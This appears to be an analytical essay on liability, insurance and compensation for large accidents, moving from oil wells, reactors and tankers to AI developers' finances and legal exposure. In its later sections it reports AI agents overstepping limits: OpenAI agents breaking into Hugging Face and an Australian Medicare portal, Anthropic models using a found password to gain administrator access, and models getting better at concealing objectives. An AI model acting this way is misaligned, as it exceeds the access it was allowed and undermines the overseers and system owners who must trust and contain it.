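About 6 per cent of producers left the industry at once, on top of the roughly 9 per cent that would have left in a normal year. Among the smallest two-fifths, about 12 per cent more left than normally would, while there was no effect among the largest fifth. The companies that left had broken environmental rules 42 per cent more often per well than those that stayed. The smaller companies that remained produced about 4 per cent less oil.

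Pollution fell too. Before the change, 7.8 per cent of departing companies abandoned wells that the state later had to deal with, and the rate then roughly halved. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 14 to 19 per cent per well. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled, fell by 44 to 67 per cent relative to the number of wells being drilled. The departure of the worst companies does not explain most of this, since blowouts fell by 62 per cent among companies that stayed throughout.

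Accidents are too rare to compare month by month, so Boomhower could not use the random timing for these environmental results and instead compared the years before and after the change. Boomhower found no other new Texas rule that seemed likely to explain the results, and blowouts in neighbouring Louisiana did not drop in the same way. A later version of the study, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019), found that most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. It also found that water violations fell noticeably among small producers but hardly changed among large ones, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Risky business* (2019). The judgment-proof theory predicts this difference, since the large companies already had enough to lose, whereas better drilling technology would probably have helped both groups.

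The bonds had this effect even though they covered only part of the possible cost. Texas estimated that plugging cost $2 per foot of depth, or $6,600 for an average well, so ten wells would have cost $66,000 to plug, against a $25,000 bond. Ho found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that in 11 of 13 states, bonds were smaller than the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. Partial cover seems to have worked in Texas because insurers could easily check a company's finances and record. They would find it much harder to price the risk of a disaster that had never happened.

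### Moving the danger to companies with less to lose

Higher liability can also push hazardous work towards companies that can't pay. Boomhower summarises two older studies that suggest this. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) argued that the number of small companies in dangerous American industries rose in the 1970s, as courts became stricter about slow-acting hazards such as workplace carcinogens. Alberini and Austin (2002) compared toxic releases between states and found fewer accidents where liability was strict, except among the smallest companies. Boomhower warns that such comparisons can mislead, because small companies may also differ in skill or experience.

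A National Research Council committee reported that some large oil companies left the tanker business in the early 1990s, largely to avoid liability. Independent owners took a bigger share of the fleet.

The most detailed evidence again comes from oil wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. About 8 per cent changed hands each year. The least valuable wells did so most often and tended to go to smaller companies. Five years after a sale, a non-producing well was 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than one that had not been sold, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026).

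Small companies with low costs can keep an old well going for longer, and wells that went to small companies were more likely to remain in production, though they produced less. This can't explain all of the difference in plugging, because the plugging figures concern wells that had already stopped producing. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, and selling it to a company that may go bankrupt is a cheap way to avoid the bill.

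One remedy is to extend liability to richer companies that can influence the operator, such as a parent company. Channelling does the opposite by exempting suppliers and charterers that may have the money to pay and the power to insist on better safety.

### Companies that police each other

American reactor owners share the bill for an accident through retrospective premiums of up to about $158 million per reactor, which gives them a reason to care about one another's safety. The blogger aashishreddy argues that this partly explains why the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island. INPO inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other companies, and gives its assessment to the owner in confidence.

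The premium is too small to explain much of this. Suppose each of the other 94 reactors has a 1-in-100,000 chance a year of an accident large enough to require the full premium. The expected cost to the owner of a single reactor is then

94 × 0.00001 × $158 million = about $149,000 a year.

Even if policing eliminated the risk, it would be worth only about $14 million a year to the whole industry. When the operators founded INPO in 1979, the premium was only $5 million per reactor, so by the same calculation the expected cost was under $5,000 a year.

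The operators had a better reason to worry about each other's safety, since an accident at one plant could close the rest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission temporarily stopped issuing new operating licences after Three Mile Island. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors and Germany closed eight.

The premium is also the same for careful and careless owners, including the owner whose reactor failed. It gives each owner a reason to make other companies safer, but an owner acting alone would bear the whole cost and get a small fraction of the benefit. The owners solve this problem by jointly funding an institute.

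Shipowners insure and police one another through protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. The main clubs share their largest claims, and a club can survey an older ship before insuring it and refuse cover until the owner makes repairs. How many accidents this prevents is hard to tell, since careful owners are more likely to accept a survey. Ships in the shadow fleet mostly do without these insurers and so avoid their surveys.

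The oil funds have no comparable influence. They charge companies a levy on each tonne of oil received, whatever the condition of the tanker, so a company that pays extra for a better ship gets no reduction.

### How much credit liability deserves in nuclear power

Unplanned shutdowns at American reactors have fallen sharply since the early 1980s. Liability rules are unlikely to have started this improvement, because the overall limit on liability rose only modestly between the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and 1988. In those years the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules on staff training, control rooms and emergency plans, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began its inspections.

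Liability may also do little to make nuclear operators safer, because an owner might pay only a small share of the damage. Suppose an accident at a single-reactor plant does $10 billion of damage to the public. After insurance and the other owners have paid their shares, the plant's owner pays $100 million, or 1 per cent. In the worked example, an operator that expected to pay so little would spend nothing on care. A company with 20 reactors would pay $100 million for each, or $2 billion, so large owners have a stronger incentive.

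The owner's own losses are a much stronger incentive than liability to the public. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, roughly fourteen times what the insurers spent on the public's claims. The owner also lost a nearly new reactor and the electricity it would have sold.

Insurers put some pressure on nuclear plants. According to aashishreddy, American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the liability cover, sends its own engineers to inspect plants and recommend improvements. But the average premium is about $1.5 million a year per site, so a 20 per cent discount for good performance would save only $300,000. An insurer's power to withdraw cover matters more, because a plant can't legally run without cover. The regulator can also close a plant, and it can write rules and fine owners who break them.

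Regulation and the owners' fear of losing their own plants have probably done much more to make nuclear operators safer than the prospect of paying victims. The effects are hard to separate, because we can't observe the same industry without liability, and the insurers and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) rely partly on the regulator's safety standards.

TEPCO's liability for a nuclear accident had no legal cap. In 2008 its staff calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit Fukushima Daiichi, far above the height the plant was built to withstand. Managers asked an engineering society to review the method instead of building defences straight away. The judgment-proof theory is one explanation, since TEPCO's net assets were less than a fifth of the compensation it now expects to owe. But the managers may have doubted the estimate, and an operator that doesn't believe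 in a danger has little reason to spend money guarding against it, however much it would owe.

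## AI: how much money victims could reach

TEPCO had net assets of about $30 billion before the Fukushima accident, far too little to pay for the damage. Some AI companies have more. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported $131 billion on hand in its October 2026 prospectus (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A developer with that much money could pay for a billion-dollar accident. After a $100 billion accident, victims might recover only part of their losses, and after one costing several trillion dollars they would recover a few per cent. Many developers are much smaller, and some may no longer exist when the harm occurs.

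| Source of money | Amount | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's insurance | Up to $300 million for OpenAI, as of October 2025 | Insurers are unwilling to sell much more |
| Developer's cash | $131 billion for Anthropic | Suppliers and lenders may claim it too |
| Developer's revenue | $16.8 billion for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 | Costs absorb most of it, and customers can leave |
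| Developer's market value | About $1.75 trillion for Anthropic on 19 November 2026 | It belongs to shareholders and could collapse |
| Customers' insurance | At most $25–50 million on a specialist AI policy | Ordinary policies may soon exclude AI |
| The state | Not fixed | Depends on politics after the event |

### The developer's insurance

OpenAI has the best-known AI insurance policy. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the company had arranged up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). The owners of a single American nuclear site carry $500 million in cover. OpenAI may have bought more since, but Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers didn't yet have enough capacity for companies that build AI models.

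Anthropic similarly warns investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of the whole insurance industry, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Its current policies also "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig (2026) in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. The warning alone would be weak evidence, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus to avoid being sued by shareholders over an omission, but a broker who sells this kind of cover agrees.

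Anthropic has already agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books. CSIS describes the money as coming from Anthropic's balance sheet, but Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance "didn't fully pay for" the settlement, so insurers may have contributed something. The settlement equals little more than 1 per cent of the cash Anthropic now holds.

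Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. Google, Microsoft and Meta already use captives for some risks. A captive's money comes from the parent, so it adds little to what victims could reach unless it also buys cover from outside insurers. It could still help victims if the developer went bankrupt, because the developer's other creditors might find it harder to take money that the captive held for claims.

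### Cash, revenue and rival creditors

*Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves than Anthropic at the end of June 2026. Its November listing raised $81 billion, but existing shareholders sold some of the shares, and Anthropic receives nothing from those sales, according to its prospectus.

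Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but that does not necessarily mean victims could collect less from it. Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing notes as the share price rose, and that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

Revenue grew from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third. Adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $1.8 billion, or 11 per cent of revenue. At that level, paying off $100 billion from profits alone would take more than thirteen years.

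Victims would also have to compete with an AI company's other creditors. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and a default on one obligation could trigger defaults on others. Customers, however, can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A disaster could therefore cut revenue within weeks while the company still owed those payments.

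Most of the $750 billion isn't a debt yet, because it is for computing that suppliers haven't provided. But if Anthropic went bankrupt and broke the contracts, American law would let the suppliers claim for their losses, normally with the same priority as accident victims. Lenders would be paid first from any assets securing their loans.

A developer with more cash than the harm it caused might still fail to pay victims in full, because its suppliers could claim the same money. Suppose the company had $131 billion left, victims were owed $100 billion and suppliers claimed $300 billion. Each group would recover about 33 per cent, so victims would receive about $33 billion. Suppliers have to subtract whatever they earn by renting the same machines to someone else, which could be most of their claim in a strong market for computing. If they claimed only $50 billion, victims would recover 87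 per cent.

### Why market value is not available money

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 19 November 2026. They opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at $97.17, for a value of about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). Although nothing had gone wrong that day, the company lost about a quarter of a trillion dollars in market value between the opening and the close.

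Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. It reflects what investors expect the company to earn in future, and it belongs to the shareholders. Victims can't collect from shareholders, who can lose their shares but owe nothing more. The company can turn its market value into cash only by selling new shares, which it would have to do after a catastrophe, when buyers would be least willing.

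Suppose an AI company owes victims $100 billion and has to raise all of it by selling new shares. If investors think the business is worth $1.75 trillion apart from that debt, the company has to give them about 6 per cent of its shares. If the accident has cut that value to $200 billion, it has to give them half. If the business is worth less than $100 billion, nobody will buy, because all the new money would go to the victims and even the whole company would be worth less than the investors had paid.

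BP's shares lost about half their value in the two months after the *Deepwater Horizon* explosion, and BP still paid more than $65 billion. It could afford this because it kept pumping oil and had fields to sell. An AI developer might not be able to keep earning in the same way, because the model that caused the disaster might be its main product, and its government might order it to stop offering that model. The Trump administration has already used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

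Victims can sometimes take ownership of the company that harmed them. When the asbestos maker Johns-Manville went bankrupt in the 1980s, a trust for its victims came to own most of the shares and drew income from the company's profits. This worked because the company had moved on to products that were still in demand. An AI company's victims could benefit in the same way if people still wanted its other models, but they would then depend on the success of the developer that had harmed them.

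### The insurance of the businesses that use AI

Someone harmed by an AI system may find it easier to sue the business that used it, such as a hospital or a bank, than the developer. That business can't recover much of the cost from the developer. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to a business customer to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that other developers have comparable terms. A company that had paid OpenAI $200,000 over those twelve months and lost a $20 million case could recover at most 1 per cent of its loss. The main exception is copyright and similar claims, for which the big developers protect their customers. Victims who have no contract with the developer aren't bound by these terms and can still sue it directly.

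The customer's own insurance might pay. Insurers wrote most existing business policies before companies widely used generative AI, and those policies are generally understood to cover it, but insurers are now seeking to exclude it. In April 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording bars claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover merely because a claimant alleges that it used AI.

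Approval lets an insurer exclude AI but doesn't require it to. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. CSIS expects exclusions to become the norm at the next renewals.

A chart from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of corporate policy. It marks cover as excluded in 90 of the 112 combinations, available in 13 and limited in nine. The count exaggerates the gap, because nobody expects every policy to cover every risk and one policy that pays is enough. Product liability and general liability policies still cover injury and property damage caused by AI defects, which matters more in a physical catastrophe than the count does. Each policy caps its payout, though, so they would be of limited help in a very large disaster.

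### Why insurers are pulling back

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. In October 2025 the Geneva Association applied them to generative AI and found that the technology failed three, had significant problems with five and passed one. According to a CSIS paper, two of the failures were the largest possible loss and information asymmetry, which means that the customer knows much more about the risk than the insurer does. The paper gives the third as the average size of a loss in one part and the frequency of losses in another.

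Insurers have no typical AI claim from which to estimate average losses. Air Canada lost C$812 because its chatbot gave a customer wrong information, while Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over its AI search summaries. CSIS groups these cases with Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement and a $25 million theft from the engineering firm Arup, and attributes all four to AI confidently generating false content. That is wrong for the last two, because Anthropic's case was about copying books and Arup's was about criminals who impersonated its executives with fake video. The amounts still vary enormously, but part of the variation comes from grouping different risks together, which an insurer could separate.

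Insurers also know little about how their customers use AI. A survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market found that insurers often can't tell whether a business uses AI at all. Careful companies therefore get no discount, and the riskiest ones are the most eager to buy insurance.

The largest obstacle to insuring catastrophes is that one fault can hit thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 million in a given year. It expects about 100 claims a year, totalling $1 billion. If the losses are independent, it will almost never have to pay more than $1.4 billion in a year, so it can charge slightly more than $1 billion in total and keep a modest reserve.

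Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and that a fault in it harms either all of them or none. The average cost is still $1 billion a year, but one year in a hundred the insurer owes $100 billion. It has to hold that much or find investors who will. If investors wanted an extra 5 per cent a year on that money for the risk, premiums would have to rise to about $6 billion. More than two-thirds of the corporate insurance buyers in a Geneva Association survey said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for explicit AI cover, but premiums in this example would be nearly six times as high.

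Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more optimistic. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, points out that every new risk lacks data and that testing an AI system is much cheaper than testing a reactor. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident every 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated one every 20,000. The insurers turned out to be about right. This is good evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster, but it doesn't show that they will cover a large one, because they still sell only $500 million of coverage for each nuclear site.

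### Who does offer cover

A small insurance market for AI risks has developed, with maximum limits of $25–50 million per customer. The specialist insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. The reinsurer Munich Re evaluated an AI tool that screens mortgage applications and insures its performance. Beazley, another specialist insurer, asks customers structured questions about how they manage AI and makes the answers a condition of cover. Several start-ups, including Armilla AI and Testudo, also compete in this market.

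These policies would cover losses from a faulty chatbot or a bad batch of loan decisions. They may also make customers more careful, since Munich Re and Beazley vet applicants before selling them a policy, much as the Texas insurers checked an oil company's record before issuing a bond. But if one faulty model harmed 1,000 businesses that each had a $50 million policy, claims could reach $50 billion, probably far more than this small specialist market could pay.

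Trout suggests that AI companies form a mutual, a non-profit insurer that they own jointly. Unlike a captive insurer, it would let victims of one developer draw on money from the others. American reactor owners spread the cost of an accident over 95 reactors, but the few frontier developers in a mutual would each have to carry a large share, possibly just after a disaster had frightened customers away from all of them.

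Whatever these layers leave unpaid falls on the victims or on the state. Since 2002 the American government has promised to share insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks. A similar backstop has been proposed for AI, but Congress hasn't created one. Congress could still approve relief after a disaster, as it did during the Covid pandemic, when it approved about $4.6 trillion. Trout's figures suggest the pandemic cost the United States roughly $16 trillion. Most of that relief went to keeping households and businesses afloat, and what each person received had little to do with what they had lost.

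### Three sizes of harm

In the deterrence model, as with oil wells and reactors, a developer takes account of an accident only up to the amount it can lose. The table compares three developers. One has $131 billion, like Anthropic, and another has $200 million. The third published its model's weights, the files anyone needs to run the model, and dissolved before any harm occurred. The table assumes that each developer's model has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a given amount of harm, and that every victim who sues wins. It shows the most each developer would pay per year to remove that risk if it cared only about damages.

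| Harm | Value to society of removing the risk | Rich developer | Small developer | Dissolved publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | $1 million | $200,000 | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $200,000 | Nothing |
| $5 trillion | $5 billion | $131 million | $200,000 | Nothing |

For the rich developer, the threat of full damages works for the first two, but it stops growing beyond $131 billion. Such a developer also gains nothing in court by reducing a possible $5 trillion disaster to a $500 billion one, because it would lose everything either way. Liability therefore does least to encourage safeguards that only limit the size of a disaster.

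If the rich developer collapsed, its owners would lose the $1.75 trillion their shares are worth, though victims could not collect that money. Counting this loss, removing the risk of a $5 trillion disaster would be worth $1.75 billion a year to the owners, about a third of what it would be worth to society. So the company's market value adds much more to deterrence than to compensation. But much of the loss would happen without any lawsuit, since customers would leave and governments might shut the model down. Liability adds most to deterrence when an accident harms people who aren't customers and the customers would otherwise stay.

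Competition weakens the threat of liability even where the developer could pay in full. Trout describes the industry as a "winner-take-most race". If a month of extra testing would cost a developer $300 million in profits lost to a rival, testing to guard against $100 billion of harm would be worthwhile for the developer only if it cut the risk by more than 3 in 1,000. The delay would cost society much less than $300 million, because customers would still get a model from the rival. The developer therefore has too little reason to wait, even when it expects to pay for all the harm.

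The small developer may be just as capable of causing a disaster, if it has trained a strong model cheaply or modified someone else's.

The dissolved publisher resembles the oil producers that went bankrupt and left their wells unplugged, except that nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Delaware, where many American start-ups are incorporated, normally allows claims against a dissolved company for three years. The company's shareholders risk no more than the money they received when it closed. A publisher that expects to last would take some account of harm in its first few years, so the "nothing" in the table is the worst case. Victims could also sue whoever used the model, but that person may have little money or be impossible to find.

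### Harm that leaves nobody to claim

Some of the harms that AI developers themselves describe would leave no court to hear a claim. Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. No damages would be paid after human extinction, however rich the developer had been. Victims would also recover little or nothing after a disaster that destroyed the legal system, or one after which an AI system or a small group had enough power to ignore judgments. People at the company have an obvious reason to avoid such outcomes, but that reason isn't legal liability.

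Defenders of liability reply that it can still reduce these risks, because the precautions that prevent small accidents may also prevent large ones. The model supports this, even if developers never expect to pay for the large disaster. Suppose the rich developer also has a 1-in-20 chance each year of a $1 billion accident, and one precaution would remove both this risk and a 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction. The developer would pay up to $50 million a year for the precaution to avoid the smaller accident alone. The small developer would pay up to $10 million, which is fifty times what it would spend to avoid the large disasters in the table.

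How well this works depends on how much the two sets of precautions overlap, and sometimes they clearly do. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and Mills describes one that used a password it had found to gain administrator access. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. The damage was small, but isolating the tests better would also help to contain a model that was trying to escape.

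In other cases, precautions against everyday accidents and against catastrophes overlap little. Safeguards against helping someone make a biological weapon prevent few everyday accidents, so everyday claims give developers little reason to pay for them. Anthropic warns that its models have become better at concealing their objectives. Training a model to stop making visible mistakes would reduce ordinary claims but might have no effect on an objective the model was hiding.

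## AI: proving a claim and finding a court

A developer with enough money to pay for a disaster still owes nothing until somebody proves a claim against it. After a reactor accident or a tanker spill, claimants have to prove only their loss and what caused it. Most people harmed by AI must also prove that the developer was careless or that its product was defective. A business that has lost only money may have no claim.

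In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government website. This is the closest thing so far to a cross-border AI accident. OpenAI admitted the break-in and apologised, and Australia decided to set up an AI safety regulator. There is no public sign that anyone sought or paid compensation.

### Negligence and defective products in America

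An American claimant usually starts with a negligence claim. The claimant must show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. Courts normally find a duty where someone's conduct creates a risk of physical injury, so proving a duty is unlikely to be the main obstacle in a case about a death or a fire.

Carelessness is harder to prove. A well-known test comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, the owner was careless if

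B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the chance of the accident it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that testing an agent without internet access would cost a developer an extra $2 million, and would prevent $50 million of damage. If the chance of that damage was 1 in 10, the expected loss was $5 million and the developer was careless. If it was 1 in 100, the expected loss was $500,000 and the developer was not. A jury would have to estimate that chance for a technology with hardly any accident record.

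Product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness, but the claimant must show a defect, often by pointing to a safer design the maker could reasonably have used. American courts have traditionally treated products as physical things. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided those claims.

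Strict liability applies to a few very dangerous activities, such as blasting. A claimant could ask a court to add AI to them. If the court agreed, AI victims would be in much the same position as victims of a tanker spill. But the usual test excludes activities in common use, and AI is now in very common use.

A claimant must also prove causation. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. To win, he would have to prove that he would otherwise have seen a doctor sooner and that earlier care would have prevented the embolism.

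Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending such claims by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault, which are probably better defences.

A claimant who has lost only money may also be unable to recover damages. In 2015 a gas well near Los Angeles began leaking, and thousands of residents moved out for months. Local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company. In 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled that they could not recover in negligence, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. The oil funds, by contrast, pay fishers for lost earnings. If a fault in one AI model stopped card payments across a country for a week, most shops would be in the same position as the Californian businesses.

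### The European rules that start on 9 December

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that day to write it into national law. A model already on sale by then stays under the 1985 directive, though a substantial later change may bring it under the new one.

The new directive makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Liability is strict, but the claimant must still show a defect, damage and a causal link, which several provisions make easier. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may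 only need to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely for the court to presume them. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

A European victim also need not pursue an American developer in the United States, because if the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is liable too. The old directive let member states cap a company's total liability for injuries from identical defective items, at no less than €70 million, and the new one removes that option.

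The directive still compensates only individuals, not companies or governments. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely economic loss or for property or data used only for work. The directive would not have helped Australia even if the portal had been in Paris, because the portal belonged to a government and the agent was not on the market.

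A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of these gaps. The European Commission put it forward in September 2022 for fault-based claims, which could have included claims by companies. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Businesses therefore depend on the ordinary law of each member state, and these laws treat economic loss quite differently.

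### Three accidents

In July 2026, during a test of their abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. In a case like this, the cause is clear once the developer admits it, and no outsider misused the agent. The loss is mostly staff time, which would be a weak claim in negligence, but hacking laws cover it. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims recover the cost of responding to a break-in if they lose at least $5,000 in a year. But the Act requires intentional access and rules out suits over negligently designed software, so a developer that let an agent loose by mistake may not be liable under it.

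On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face break-in (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST argues that OpenAI switched off its agents' cyber safeguards and gave them tasks that they could not solve as intended. It alleges that staff caused the break-in knowingly or in "willful blindness". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards. If a court accepts the argument about wilful blindness, it could treat a break-in by an AI agent as the developer's own act.

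But LASST is seeking an injunction, mainly under California's Unfair Competition Law, which doesn't provide for damages, so Hugging Face would receive no money if LASST won. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) notes that Anthropic also regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

If an AI model helps someone make a weapon that kills people, the developer will argue that the attacker, not the model, caused the deaths. American courts accepted this argument from the makers of the fertiliser used in the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995. But in 2003 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims that Boeing should have built stronger cockpit doors before the attacks of 11 September 2001, reasoning that hijackers were a foreseeable danger. AI developers are in a position closer to Boeing's,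 since they test their models for this kind of misuse and publish warnings about it. It is hard to predict whether judges will agree.

The victims must also prove that the model made a difference. Let r₀ be the attacker's chance of success without the model and r₁ the chance with it. If the attack succeeded, the probability that it needed the model is

(r₁ − r₀) ÷ r₁

A civil court asks whether the model more likely than not caused the attack to succeed. If the model raised the attacker's chance of success from 4 to 6 per cent, the probability that it caused the success is 33 per cent, and the victims lose. If it raised the chance from 2 to 6 per cent, the probability is 67 per cent, and they win. So to win on statistics alone, the victims must show that the model more than doubled the attacker's chances. A saved conversation in which the model corrected the mistake that had been stopping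 the attacker would be stronger evidence than any estimate of the attacker's chances without the model.

Claims are even harder to prove when a model's weights are open. Suppose a company publishes a model, a stranger retrains it to remove its safeguards, and a third person uses the altered version to commit a crime. The company will say that the model was safe when released. The claimant could reply that a safeguard anyone can remove is itself a defect, and that everybody in the industry knew this would happen. Under the European directive, a person who substantially changes a product and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but not a company that builds such software into a commercial product. The exemption would protect a hobbyist, who probably couldn't have paid much compensation anyway.

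| Accident | Must the claimant prove fault or defect? | Tracing the source | Misuse by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | No | Easy | Operator usually still liable, except in war |
| Tanker | No | Usually easy | Fund pays after sabotage, except in war |
| Agent breaks in | Yes, and under hacking law usually intent or knowledge | Easy if the developer discloses it | Seldom an issue |
| Model helps make a weapon | Yes | Depends on finding the attacker's records | The developer's main defence |
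| Altered open weights | Yes | Often very hard | The developer's main defence |

### The agent in the Medicare portal

The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian Medicare portal was doing an ordinary research task, looking for figures on medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June 2026, Australian time (18 June in San Francisco, the date some accounts give), the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent read internal files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server.

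OpenAI had built the model for internal use, without the safeguards of its public products. The company found the break-in only in August, when it reviewed billions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. At 2.42 a.m. Canberra time on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

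Nobody noticed the email until the next afternoon. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) points out that OpenAI employed roughly 75 people in Australia and had hired lobbyists who knew how to reach ministers' offices, so it could easily have telephoned.

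Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach in New York on 24 September, Australian time. His *Press conference* (2026) describes a portal holding "non-sensitive Medicare information" and gives no sign that the agent took personal data. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" but the delay in reporting the breach unacceptable, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) counts at least four breached government websites.

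OpenAI apologised on 29 September, saying it was "working to do better", and Albanese described the company as constructive since the disclosure (Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026)). OpenAI also promised an Australian task force to help prevent future attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to apologise to a parliamentary inquiry. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to come. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that Kwon promised immediate notice of future breaches and a review of agent testing back to November 2025, and supported mandatory reporting. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that Anthropic would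 have given notice within days.

On 10 November the Australian government announced its response, which centres on a new regulator and a duty on AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). The regulator would also be able to penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies and plans to legislate in 2027.

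### Crime, damages and an unknown bill

Some Australian experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales argues that OpenAI could simply have disconnected the computer from the internet. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

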